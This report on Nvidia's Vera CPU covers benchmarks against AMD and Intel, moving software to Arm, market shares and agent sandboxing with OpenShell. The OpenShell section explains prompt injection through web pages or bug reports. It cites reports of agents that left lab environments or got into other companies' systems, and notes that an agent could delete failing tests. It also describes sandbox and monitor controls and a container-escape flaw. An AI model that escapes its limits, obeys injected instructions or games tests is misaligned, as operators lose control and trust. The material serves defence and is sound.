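AMD's newer generation, Venice, outperforms Vera in AMD's own tests. AMD followed the setup in Nvidia's white paper, including the GNU compiler, and claimed 2.2 times Vera's throughput and 1.2 times its performance per core. Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* points out that the two claims rest on different chips. The throughput figure comes from a 256-core model rated at 600 watts, and the per-core figure comes from a 96-core model. AMD listed the 96-core model at 600 watts too, although the closest model in its range is rated at 500.

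The 256-core chip would suit a company that runs many light sandboxes and can accept slower cores. By rated CPU power, it scores about 1.7 points per watt, compared with 1.0 for Vera at its highest setting. Vera's memory makes up part of the difference. Nvidia says it uses 30 to 40 watts per CPU, compared with well over 100 in many large x86 servers. Neither company's scores include power measurements.

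Other AMD claims have weaker support. Wccftech cites a claim that even the 2024 EPYCs beat Vera by 2.37 times on agentic work. In a methodology note for such comparisons, AMD explains that it took results for six workloads on Grace, Vera's predecessor, and multiplied them by 1.63, the average gain from Grace to Vera in Phoronix's tests. This method assumes every workload gains equally, which Phoronix's results contradict.

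Intel's newer Clearwater Forest chips, with up to 288 small cores, do well on total throughput but are slower per core, according to ServeTheHome. The closer rival would be Diamond Rapids, which Intel had not launched when ServeTheHome made its comparison in July.

All these tests cover only CPUs. SPEC's integer suite also leaves out the floating-point arithmetic that engineering and scientific programs rely on. In November Nvidia claimed 1.9 times the performance in its own scientific computing tests, but a company with such programs should test them itself.

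### How to run a fair trial

A company can test CPU-only tasks now by renting Vera in Oracle's cloud. A full trial has to wait for a Vera RTX Pro server, which the supplier may lend or make available remotely.

1. **Choose the tasks.** Take 20 or more real tasks from the agents' logs, in the proportions in which they occur. Include those that never touch a GPU. Fix the input files and decide what counts as a correct result.
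2. **Match the machines.** Use the same number and model of GPUs, the same drives and network, and enough memory in both. For the x86 machine, pick the CPU the company would really buy: one with fast cores if users wait for each agent, or one with many cores if total output matters more.
3. **Set the power limits.** Test Vera at the power setting the server room can support.
4. **Replay, then run live.** A model may take different steps each time, which can hide a 10% difference between CPUs. Record an agent's commands once and replay them on both machines. Then let the agent work freely, and count failed tasks as well as finished ones.
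5. **Time the whole task.** Measure from the request to the correct result, and log the time spent on the model, GPU tools and CPU tools separately. Repeat each task at least ten times, and compare the slowest runs as well as the median.
6. **Increase the load.** Start with one agent, go up to the expected number, and continue until tasks take too long.
7. **Record energy and price.** Measure power at the socket, including fans and memory, and divide the energy used by the number of correct results. Then add up the purchase price, electricity, support and the cost of moving software to Arm, and divide by the tasks the machine should complete in its lifetime.

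Suppose the x86 server costs $200,000 over its life and completes a million tasks, which is 20 cents per task. If the Vera server completes 1.1 million, it is cheaper per task as long as its lifetime cost is below $220,000.

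## Moving enterprise software from Intel and AMD to Vera

A company that buys a Vera RTX Pro server does not have to move all its software to Arm. Programs on different machines exchange data over the network in formats that do not depend on the instruction set, so an agent on Vera can query a payroll system that stays on an Intel server. Only the programs on the Vera machine need Arm versions, including the operating system, the agent's software, the tools it starts, and whatever the company uses to monitor, back up and secure the server. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA Engineers the Agentic Data Center*, similarly sees Vera as a processor for coordinating agents, not a general replacement for Intel and AMD chips.

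### The steps of a move

The work starts with an inventory of installed software, which should come from the machines, not from a list of approved applications. On Linux, the command `file` shows the instruction set of any compiled program. People tend to forget small programs such as backup clients, security scanners, licence managers and plug-ins. Agents make the inventory harder because they install packages and download tools as they work, but their sandbox logs show what they have used.

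The next step is to find out which of these programs already have Arm builds. Programs in Python, JavaScript or Java often run unchanged, because they run on an interpreter or virtual machine, and Arm versions of those have existed for years. But many Python and Java packages contain compiled parts, each of which needs an Arm build. Programs in C, C++, Go or Rust need recompiling. Only the vendor can supply an Arm build of closed commercial software, so one missing product can delay the whole move.

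Programs that use CUDA need checking too. Their GPU code does not depend on the CPU, but the code that prepares the data and starts work on the GPU does. An engineering package that uses Nvidia GPUs on an x86 server therefore needs an Arm release before it can run on Vera.

If a program has no Arm build, the simplest solution is usually to leave it on an x86 server and let the agent call it over the network. The company can also replace the program or run it through an emulator such as QEMU. Emulation is slow enough to cancel any advantage of a faster CPU, so it suits only small tools that run rarely.

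Most companies run agents' tools in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A container image built for x86 will not start on Vera. Developers can publish two versions under one image name, and each machine downloads the version for its processor. They should build the Arm version on an Arm machine, since building it under emulation on x86 can take many times as long.

The major Linux distributions have Arm editions. Windows Server and older virtualisation products need checking, because their vendors developed them for x86 and may offer only limited Arm support. Even where the same virtualisation software runs on both, an operator cannot move a running virtual machine from an x86 host to an Arm host, and has to build a new one and copy the data across. Copying a database's rows is safer than copying its files on disk.

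Licensing can also change the cost. If a vendor charges per core, a company that moves from two 64-core chips to two Veras pays 38% more in licence fees per server, while one moving from two 128-core chips pays 31% less. Some contracts also name the supported processors, so a program that runs well on Arm may still come without support.

Finally, the company runs both versions side by side. It might send 1% of the work to the Arm machines, compare results, errors and response times with those on x86, and raise the share in stages. It should keep building the x86 version from the same source code so that it can switch back within minutes. The company can start most of this work before a Vera server arrives, because missing packages and failed builds will show up on any rented Arm machine, and only the speed tests require Vera.

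### What usually fails

| Cause | How it shows | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A program or container built only for x86 | "Exec format error" at the start, or a container that restarts again and again | Publish both versions, and restrict x86-only jobs to x86 machines |
| A package without an Arm build | Installation fails, or compiles the package from source and takes far longer | Build the package once and keep it on an internal server |
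| Code that uses Intel's vector instructions directly | The compiler reports missing header files or unknown instructions | Use the Arm equivalents or a translation library |
| A different size of memory page (some Arm systems use 64 KB, x86 uses 4 KB) | A program stops at the start and complains about the page size | Choose a 4 KB system kernel or rebuild the program |
| The C type `char`, which is signed on x86 Linux and normally unsigned on Arm Linux | Loops that never end, or negative values that turn positive | Set the compiler option for signed characters |
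| Small differences in rounding | Tests fail in the last decimal places | Allow a tolerance, once an engineer has agreed to it |
| Threads that share data without proper synchronisation | Rare crashes or wrong values, mostly under heavy load | Correct the code and run a tool that detects such errors |

The last of these is the most dangerous because it can get through testing. Suppose one thread writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to show it is ready. On x86, other cores see the two writes in that order. Arm allows them to see the flag first, unless the programmer has added an instruction that enforces the order. A second thread may then read the old result. A program can contain this mistake for ten years on x86 without any sign of it, then produce a wrong figure once in several million runs on Arm. This is a good reason to run the old and new systems in parallel for a long period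 where the results matter, as in billing or engineering.

### What large users have done

Google has published the most detailed account of such a move. In October 2025 it reported that it had prepared about 30,000 internal applications for Arm, and that YouTube, Gmail and BigQuery were running on both x86 and its own Arm processor, Axion. Its engineers found the problems they had expected with rounding, threads and vector instructions, but modern compilers and testing tools dealt with most of them. They spent more time on tests that depended too heavily on the old x86 servers, complicated build systems for the oldest services, and production settings.

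Google had dedicated engineers move its first large applications to Arm by hand. Doing the same for the rest would have taken too long, so it automated much of the work. One system moves jobs to Arm gradually and takes them off again if they crash or run slowly. Google's researchers studied 38,156 code changes from the project and tested an AI agent on 245 past changes. The agent, which used 2025 models, repaired the failing tests in about 30% of cases. Current models would probably do better.

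Google says Axion gives up to 65% more performance for the money than comparable x86 machines in its cloud, which helps explain the effort. Amazon has gone further in adopting Arm hardware. It said in 2025 that its Arm-based Graviton chips had made up more than half of the new CPU capacity in its cloud for three years in a row.

An ordinary company has far fewer programs to move than Google, and much open-source software already runs on Arm because of the cloud companies' work. But Google builds nearly all its software from its own source code, while a manufacturer or hospital buys much of its software as finished products and can only ask the vendor for an Arm version.

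Users of Grace, Vera's predecessor, offer a closer comparison. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*, reports that customers also use these servers for work unrelated to agents. Early in 2026, Meta agreed to a large deployment of Grace CPUs without GPUs. These sales show that Nvidia's Arm servers can do ordinary data-centre work at scale, but not how long each customer's move took or how many programs stayed on x86. A buyer could ask Nvidia for both figures from a reference customer in the same industry.

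### Who is likely to switch first

C.R. Howdyshell is chief executive of Advizex, an Ohio company that installs Nvidia systems for other businesses. He told Martin that enterprises set standards and "live by the standards", and that many are still new to Arm. He thinks Vera could eventually become one of those standards, but expects "a heavier lift initially". He thinks the first buyers will be companies that want to be seen as early adopters, and most enterprises are not like that. This is only one person's opinion, but his doubts deserve some weight because Advizex would profit from selling these servers.

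Howdyshell also believes that performance, price for performance and availability could win customers. Outside comparisons show Vera with a small lead over AMD's fastest cores of 2024, but AMD claims it has since overtaken Vera. Nobody can judge price for performance yet, because the manufacturers have not published prices for the new servers.

Availability may be the strongest of the three arguments, since x86 chips have been scarce all year. In February, Intel told Reuters that its inventory would be lowest in the first quarter and that supply would then improve, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Futurum describes delivery delays and rising prices. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) found that demand for server CPUs still exceeded supply in the third quarter.

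Nvidia has secured its supplies for longer. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Those agreements do not guarantee a Vera server for any particular company, since the largest cloud customers order far more. AMD told Reuters in February that it was confident of meeting demand. A buyer with an urgent project should compare written delivery dates for both kinds of server.

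The number of servers matters as much as the price of each. In the earlier cost example, a Vera server that completed 10% more tasks was worth $20,000 more over its lifetime. If Vera and x86 servers cost the same and the move takes $200,000 of engineers' time, the company needs ten Vera servers to break even. With two, it would lose $160,000. Google could spread the cost of its tools over a huge number of machines, which is one reason cloud companies moved first. A company whose agents use only Python and common open-source tools may have almost nothing to port, so switching could be worthwhile even for a single server.

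Porting software to Arm does not necessarily tie a company to Nvidia, because the same programs can generally run on Amazon's and Google's Arm chips. More suppliers are coming. Qualcomm announced an Arm server CPU, the Dragonfly C1000, in June, with Meta as its main customer, according to FactSet (2026). Dependence comes more from Nvidia's other software. Burke warns that switching costs add up when a customer also relies on that software for security and for running the data centre.

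### Nvidia's CPU revenue

Nvidia expects $20 billion from CPUs this year, about three-quarters of the $27.1 billion that Martin gives for Intel's data centre business. Kress said in November that Nvidia could more than double that figure next year, which would take it above $40 billion. Intel's data centre business would have to grow by 48% to reach $40 billion.

FactSet notes that Nvidia's figure is for the fiscal year ending in January 2027, while Intel's is for calendar 2026. The $20 billion was a forecast Kress gave in May. This is a small business for Nvidia, averaging $5 billion a quarter, against total data centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, as NVIDIA reported.

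A customer who buys one of Nvidia's own racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, gets Vera CPUs whether or not it would have chosen them. The part of the $20 billion that comes from racks is therefore weak evidence of Vera's appeal against Intel and AMD. Neither Kress's forecast nor the headline results separate rack sales from standalone sales, and any split would depend on how much of a rack's price Nvidia assigns to the CPUs.

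The figures for Grace suggest that the share from GPU systems is large. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.5 million Grace CPUs in 2025, based on one Grace for every two GPUs in an AI cluster. By comparison, Nvidia sold the hundreds of thousands of standalone Grace servers, which hold one or two CPUs each, over several years. The share may be smaller for Vera, since several manufacturers now offer it without GPUs. But until Nvidia publishes standalone sales, the $20 billion is weak evidence that companies are choosing Vera over x86.

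### Market shares

Estimates of the server CPU market differ mainly in what they count. Most of the figures below come from Mercury Research, which tracks shipments by Intel and AMD. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 are in Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, and its second-quarter results are in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026). *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) gives AMD's share for the third quarter.

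| Period and measure | Intel | AMD | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026, x86 revenue (Mercury) | 53.8% (calculated) | 46.2% | Not counted |
| First quarter, x86 units (Mercury) | 66.8% | 33.2% | Not counted |
| Second quarter, x86 units (Mercury) | 65.5% | 34.5% | Not counted |
| Second quarter, x86 units, adjusted for embedded chips (Mercury) | 53.6% | 46.4% | Not counted |
| Third quarter, x86 units (Mercury) | 64.5% (calculated) | 35.5% | Not counted |
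| Third quarter, units (Jon Peddie Research) | 65.9% | 34.1% | Not counted |
| Published in June, data centre CPUs, measure not given (Burke) | 45.3% | 29.7% | 25.0% (calculated) |

AMD's share of revenue is much higher than its share of units, so its average server chip sells for more. Part of the gap arises because Intel includes chips for network and storage equipment in its server figures, and AMD does not. When Mercury adjusted for this, AMD's share of units in the second quarter rose by almost 12 points. As suppliers of ordinary servers, the two companies are therefore closer in size than their unadjusted unit shares suggest.

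Arm's share is harder to measure, since Amazon and Google do not sell their chips to others. Semiconductor Engineering put it at about 15% of units in 2025, based on roughly 22 million x86 chips, 2.5 million Graces and perhaps a million of the cloud companies' own chips. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) forecast that it would pass 20% for the first time because of the cloud companies' chips and Nvidia's racks. Tom's Hardware reported a much higher figure, over 45% of revenue in the first quarter, but this is the share of spending on whole servers. The full price of an Nvidia rack counts as Arm revenue, although most of the money pays for GPUs.

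The server CPU market is growing fast enough for Nvidia, Intel and AMD all to sell more, so Nvidia's growth has not yet reduced Intel's sales. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.13 million server CPUs from Intel and AMD in the third quarter, 23% more than a year earlier. Intel's data centre revenue rose 59% in the second quarter. TrendForce attributes the demand to the shift from training to agents. It says AI clusters used to have about one CPU for every eight GPUs, but inference clusters are moving towards one CPU per GPU.

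Cloud companies will largely decide how widely Vera is used. Liang (2026) argues in *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test* that Nvidia needs them to adopt Vera at scale to challenge Intel and AMD. Oracle and CoreWeave were among the first customers. Amazon and Google have less reason to buy because they design their own Arm CPUs. SemiAnalysis points out that those chips have already closed off part of Intel's market.

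### How Intel and AMD have answered

Intel has concentrated on securing customers. It has reportedly signed ten long-term CPU supply agreements, including one with Google. Google has also prepared 30,000 applications for Arm, so its agreement with Intel suggests that large users will run both Arm and x86 chips for years. Intel is also paying more attention to its resellers. An executive at one of them told Martin that Intel's sales teams had become more active after a lull.

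AMD has challenged Nvidia more openly. Its main competitor to Vera is Venice. The top model has 256 cores, 16 memory channels and up to 1,024 megabytes of shared cache, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. In June, AMD estimated that a rack of Venice chips would deliver 3.3 times the performance of a Vera rack. In *AMD fires back at Nvidia*, Roach (2026) advised readers to check the footnotes. After Nvidia published its own Vera results in July, an AMD executive said he was "very happy" to see them because he had expected AMD's lead to be smaller.

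AMD also disputes Nvidia's claim that Vera was designed for agents, a description Burke largely accepts. In Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP and chief Zen architect rebuke claims*, AMD's representatives say that nobody knew four years ago how important agents would become. This is a reasonable objection to the marketing, since server chips take years to design. It matters less to buyers, because fast cores and plenty of memory bandwidth help agents whatever the designers intended.

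AMD's sales give it little reason for alarm. In August it reported that its data centre revenue, which includes GPUs, had more than doubled in a year and that demand for EPYC was accelerating (AMD, 2026).

### Nvidia's partnership with Intel

Nvidia competes with Intel but is also its partner and shareholder. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and completed the share purchase that December. Under the same agreement, Intel is to build x86 server CPUs to Nvidia's requirements, which Nvidia will sell in its AI systems. Intel will also make PC chips that include Nvidia graphics.

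The server chip is a custom version of Intel's Xeon with Nvidia's NVLink connection. Futurum says it will let x86 cores share memory directly with Nvidia's GPUs. Customers could get the fast link without moving their software to Arm, which would remove one of Vera's main advantages in Nvidia's large systems. The chip would make less difference in servers with RTX Pro cards, which connect over ordinary PCIe with either kind of CPU.

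Futurum describes the chip as a joint project, not a finished product. A company that depends on x86 should ask its supplier about the chip, but delay a purchase only if the supplier can quote a model and a delivery date. Nvidia's investment suggests that it expects to serve x86 customers for a long time, so a company that keeps its software on x86 is unlikely to lose access to Nvidia's GPUs.

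## Setting limits on an agent with OpenShell

An agent's commands normally run with all the permissions of the user account that starts them. If a developer starts a coding agent from an ordinary account, the agent can read the developer's passwords, delete other projects and send files to any address on the internet. The developer can instruct the model not to do this, but the model may misread the task. It may also follow instructions hidden in a web page or a bug report, an attack known as prompt injection. Training makes such failures rarer but does not rule them out.

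Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* cites summer 2026 reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute about agents that went beyond their limits. Some reached the open internet from a laboratory environment or got into other companies' systems. These agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the cases do not show how often an ordinary agent would do this. Nvidia argues that the final limits belong in the environment where the agent runs, because prompts and model safeguards influence what an agent tries but still depend on how the model behaves.

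OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source software for setting such limits, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It runs the agent in a sandbox, and a text file called the policy lists what the agent may access. The operating system and a network proxy enforce the policy regardless of the model's output. Nvidia says agents such as Claude Code and Codex run in OpenShell without changes. OpenShell also works without a Vera server, on a laptop or any cluster that runs containers.

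### How OpenShell enforces a policy

Nvidia (2026) describes four components of OpenShell. The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and distributes their policies. The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its files and processes. The supervisor checks outgoing requests and controls the use of passwords and keys. The policy prover checks mathematically whether a policy stays within limits the organisation has set. A security team could, for example, rule out access to the payroll system and let developers write their own policies within that limit.

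Nvidia's documents differ on where the supervisor runs. The October description puts it completely outside the sandbox, but an Nvidia architecture page puts it inside every sandbox workload, where it starts the agent as a restricted process. Version 0.1 brought new isolation mechanisms, which may explain the difference. A security team should check where the supervisor runs in the version it installs, because one outside the sandbox would be harder for a compromised agent to attack.

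The overview of version 0.1.7 by Nvidia divides the rules into four groups:

| Rules | What they limit | Starting position | Can an operator change them while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Folders the agent can read or write | Closed unless listed | No |
| Processes | The agent's user account and its requests to the operating system | No administrator rights | No |
| Network | Addresses, the programs that may contact them, and the requests they may send | All outgoing connections closed | Yes |
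| Credentials | Where each password or key works | The sandbox holds only placeholders | Yes, though a new variable needs a new process |

To change the file or process rules, an operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from loosening the rules during a task. The file rules rely on Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel that blocks access to unlisted folders even if the user account has permission to open them. A second kernel feature, seccomp, blocks dangerous requests to the operating system, such as those a program might use to gain administrator rights.

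The sandbox has its own private network, whose only exit leads to the proxy. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy uses the kernel to identify which program opened a connection and takes a fingerprint of the program file. It then looks for a rule that allows that program to reach the requested address and port. If someone swaps the program for another during the session, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy blocks the connection.

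For web services, the proxy can also decrypt and check each request, so it can let an agent read customer orders but not delete them. An operator has to turn on these checks for each address by naming the protocol. Otherwise the proxy checks only the program, the address and the port, and the agent can send anything once it has a connection.

If an agent's tool needs a key for cloud storage, the sandbox contains only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key when the request leaves. Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* explains that OpenShell rejects the request unless the address, port and path all match those registered for that key. The agent cannot leak the real key because it never holds it, but it can still use the key for anything the rules allow. A key that can only read files is therefore safer than one that can also delete them.

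### A policy for one repository

Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, describes a coding agent that may edit and test in one repository without asking at every step, while the rest of the system stays closed to it. Nvidia doesn't include a policy file with this example, but the schema is detailed enough to write one. The policy below assumes a Python project called "shop". The developer puts a copy of the repository in the sandbox and makes it the agent's working directory.

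```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only:
    - /usr
    - /lib
    - /etc
    - /proc
    - /dev/urandom
  read_write:
    - /tmp
    - /dev/null
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox
network_policies:
  fetch_code:
    endpoints:
      - host: github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
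        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /example/shop.git/info/refs
              query:
                service: git-upload-pack
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /example/shop.git/git-upload-pack
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git
  packages:
    endpoints:
      - host: pypi.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
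        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
      - host: files.pythonhosted.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3.12
```

The agent also needs a route to its model. The example omits it because it depends on the provider.

**Files.** The setting `include_workdir` opens the repository for reading and writing, so the agent can edit code and run tests without asking anyone. It can read the system's programs and settings but not change them. The agent cannot open the developer's home folder, keys or other projects because they are not on the list. The sample in Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies* opens the whole `/sandbox` folder for writing, which is simpler but too broad if that folder holds a second project.

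By default, OpenShell uses Landlock on a "best effort" basis. If the kernel does not support Landlock, OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without this protection. The example therefore uses `hard_requirement`, which stops the sandbox from starting if Landlock is missing. It also blocks startup if a listed folder does not exist, so it takes more care to set up.

**Fetching code.** Two exact rules let the agent download updates to this one repository but not upload its own changes. A developer reviews the changes and uploads them from outside the sandbox. The ready-made `read-only` setting would not work because it blocks POST requests, which Git uses to download code. The `read-write` setting would allow POST requests to every GitHub repository that the agent's credentials can reach.

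**Packages.** The project's tests need Python packages, so Python may download from the public package index. This is the weakest part of the policy, because the rule applies to every Python script the agent writes and anyone can publish a package on the index. A company with stricter needs can replace the two public addresses with the address of an internal server that holds only approved packages.

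Both groups of network rules contain the line `enforcement: enforce`. Without it, according to Nvidia's guide, OpenShell runs the rules in `audit` mode, where the proxy logs forbidden requests but lets them through. Nvidia recommends starting in `audit` to learn what the agent needs, then switching to `enforce` once the rules fit.

### Approvals and access

When an agent tries to reach an address that is not in the policy, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to an operator. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the address to the sandbox's policy, where it stays until someone destroys the sandbox. An approval meant for one download can therefore leave the address open for weeks in a long-lived sandbox.

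Approvals also take time. If a company runs 20 agents, each needs 15 approvals a day, and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks take ten hours a day. That is more than one person's full-time job, and a tired operator will start approving everything. It is better to keep manual approval for unusual requests and allow recurring ones in the policy, limited to the programs and paths that need them.

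OpenShell groups blocked connections and proposes new rules with confidence scores, according to Red Hat, an active contributor to the software. These proposals are based on what the agent tried to do, which may include mistakes or actions caused by a prompt injection. An operator should treat each proposal as a request and ask which part of the task needs it.

The right balance depends on what the agent could damage. Nvidia's security teams suggest four levels:

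1. Coding with disposable data needs no production credentials, a restricted network and a recording of the session.
2. Work with approved services before release adds short-lived identities, masked data and limits on spending.
3. Changes to live systems need access for one task at a time and human approval of anything with a high impact.
4. Tests of frontier models or of models without safeguards need the strongest isolation and automatic quarantine.

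The repository example belongs at the first level. If the same agent could deploy its code to customers, it would be at the third.

### Logs and the signs of a bad policy

Operators can use the command `openshell logs` to read a sandbox's log, which includes denied connections, violations in `audit` mode and folders that Landlock had to skip. Nvidia also documents an option to export the logs in OCSF, a common format for security events, so that a company can collect them in its existing monitoring system. The amount of detail depends on the policy. If the proxy does not inspect requests to an address, the log shows which program connected to it but not what the program sent.

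| What the operator sees | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The log lists violations, but no request fails | The rules are in `audit` mode | Switch to `enforce` |
| A warning that Landlock is unavailable | The kernel does not support it, so its file rules are not in force | Update the system and require Landlock |
| The sandbox does not start | The policy requires Landlock, and a listed folder is missing | Correct the path |
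| Requests fail with error 403 | A rule is missing, or a program sent a key's placeholder to the wrong address | Read the explanation in the error and add the narrowest rule that works |
| The agent can reach almost nothing | The policy file contains an error, and OpenShell has loaded a restrictive default | Correct the file |
| One agent works and another does not | The default policy does not cover the second agent | Add its programs and addresses |
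| The log never shows a denial | The rules may be too broad | Compare them with what the agent has used, and remove the rest |

Nvidia's *Supported Agents* lists full default coverage for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, partial coverage for OpenCode and none for Codex, so the difference can surprise a team that changes supplier.

Users soon complain about a policy that is too tight, but one that is too loose can go unnoticed for months because the agent's work succeeds. Keeping policy files in version control, like program code, lets a second person review each change and shows later who widened a rule and why.

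### Who uses OpenShell

Nvidia (2026) described OpenShell as an early preview in June, and has since begun regular stable releases. In November, Nvidia gave the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that also looks after the container system Kubernetes. Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, says that the organisations building OpenShell into their products will govern it, which should reduce customers' dependence on Nvidia. OpenShell joined at the foundation's entry level for young projects, which is called "Sandbox" but is unrelated to agents' sandboxes.

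At the Washington conference, Nvidia named ten American adopters: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. "Adopted" can mean anything from a trial to a finished product. The table lists these companies alongside others that Nvidia named in June.

| Company | What it does with OpenShell | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Built its desktop agent, Arc, on it | Built |
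| Perplexity | Adds it to its Windows app | Beta promised for the week of the conference |
| Cadence | Secures an agent that designs and checks chips | In use in June, with Nvidia as the first customer |
| SAP | Embeds it in Joule Studio, its system for building agents | Under way in June |
| Siemens | Adds it to an agent for chip and circuit-board design | Under way in June |
| Red Hat | Adds it to its AI platform | Tested in May; integration under way in June |
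| Canonical | Adds it to Ubuntu Linux | Planned in June |
| CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Rockwell Automation, Skild AI | Listed as adopters in December | Nvidia's summary names no product or date |

CrowdStrike and Palantir had already announced work with Nvidia in June, but those announcements were about its Nemotron models. Customers of the companies in the last row should ask which product and version contains OpenShell, whether it is on by default, and who writes the policy.

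### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents. It runs the agent's loop and stores the history of each session. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, compares three ways to run it:

| Version | Sandboxes | Service and session history | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted sandboxes, since May | Customer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
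| Self-hosted Managed Agents, since November | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or another provider |

OpenShell can supply the sandboxes that the customer runs. Red Hat tested this in May with the second version. A small program on the customer's machine, called the worker, checks Anthropic's queue for tasks. When a user starts a task, the worker picks it up inside a new OpenShell sandbox, where it runs the model's commands and edits files. It sends the results back to Anthropic, and OpenShell destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Because the worker fetches its own tasks, a locked-down sandbox needs only one outgoing connection, to the queue. The test worked on a laptop and a cluster, but Red Hat called it an early validation and said it was not yet part of a product.

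Red Hat also says the customer's data "stays home", which is only partly true. The files remain on the customer's machine, but the results of the agent's commands go into the model's prompt. If the agent opens a customer record, the record's contents go to Anthropic unless something removes them first. OpenShell limits which files the agent can open, so the policy also determines what the model provider may receive.

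The November version lets companies run the agent's control software themselves and keep its credentials and session history in-house, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*. Anthropic offers it for private clouds and companies' own data centres (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). It is in private beta, and customers can get it only through their Anthropic account team. Whoever runs the model still receives the prompts. Red Hat's test came before this version, so a company should repeat it before relying on the combination.

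### What a sandbox cannot do

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within those limits. Because the repository policy lets the agent edit the repository, OpenShell would allow it to delete tests that keep failing, write code with a security hole, or remove a feature that customers need. Catching such errors requires a review of the changes, ideally with tests that the agent cannot alter.

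The same applies to permitted services. An agent that may send email can send a confidential file to the wrong customer, and one that may rent cloud servers can run up a large bill. Nvidia's security teams acknowledge that a policy can be wrong and that an allowed service can have effects beyond the company's controls. The policy prover does not solve this because it only compares a policy with the ceiling that people have set. Some security companies are adding models that judge an agent's behaviour, but those models can make mistakes too. Nvidia wants to run them on its Groq hardware.

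A sandbox can also have its own flaws. Most of the published evidence on OpenShell comes from Nvidia and Red Hat, which both develop it, so there is little independent evidence of how well it withstands attack. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that in 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in related software, Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw, which let a program escape its container, was not in OpenShell, but agents that use GPUs in containers often depend on the toolkit as well, so operators need to keep both up to date.

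Kubernetes can map a container's administrator account to an account with no privileges on the host, which limits the damage if an agent escapes the container. OpenShell leaves this protection off by default, and Nvidia says in its guide that it has not verified the protection with its GPU software. Agents on a Vera RTX Pro server are supposed to use GPU tools, so buyers should test the protection before they depend on it.

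Nvidia launched a monitoring system called Sentry in September as a second line of defence. Bosch (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*, describes the combination of OpenShell and Sentry as software containment with independent hardware monitoring. Sentry works with the BlueField-4 data processor, separately from the CPU that runs the agent, and Nvidia says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. Buyers therefore have a reason to check whether their server has BlueField-4 or the older BlueField-3.

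### Other ways to isolate an agent

An ordinary container separates an agent's files from the rest of the machine, but its network rules usually apply to the whole container, so they cannot allow Git to reach GitHub while blocking every other program. For an agent that needs no network or credentials, a container with its network switched off may be enough, and it is much simpler to run.

Smaller tools offer some of the same protections. Assay's *Sandbox Policies Reference* describes a sandbox that also uses Landlock to control file access, but lists outgoing traffic filtering as a future feature. The sandbox may suit a developer who mainly wants to protect local files, but it would not stop an agent from sending the repository elsewhere.

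A virtual machine isolates an agent better than a container does because it has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not immediately expose the host. It takes more memory and usually starts more slowly. It does not control which web requests an agent may send or where a key works, so it complements OpenShell's rules. Red Hat lists small virtual machines among the environments where OpenShell can run, and a company that runs code from strangers should consider them.

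## Making agents faster and more accurate

Suppose a delivery company asks an agent to plan tomorrow's routes for 30 vans. The agent has to find the orders, choose a tool, write and run a program that uses it correctly, and fix any mistakes. cuOpt, a CUDA-X library for routing problems, would be a good choice. An agent that does not know about cuOpt may spend many steps on a slower method. One that calls it with the wrong settings may produce a plan that breaks the limits on drivers' hours.

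The table shows where the time might go in a run of 40 steps that take six seconds each.

| Part of each step | Time per step | Time over 40 steps | What Nvidia offers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading new text (prefill) | 0.5 s | 20 s | GPU racks such as the GB300 NVL72 |
| Writing 250 tokens at 100 a second (decode) | 2.5 s | 100 s | The partnership with Cerebras |
| Running tools | 2 s | 80 s | The Vera RTX Pro server |
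| Security checks | 1 s | 40 s | Groq 3 LPX |

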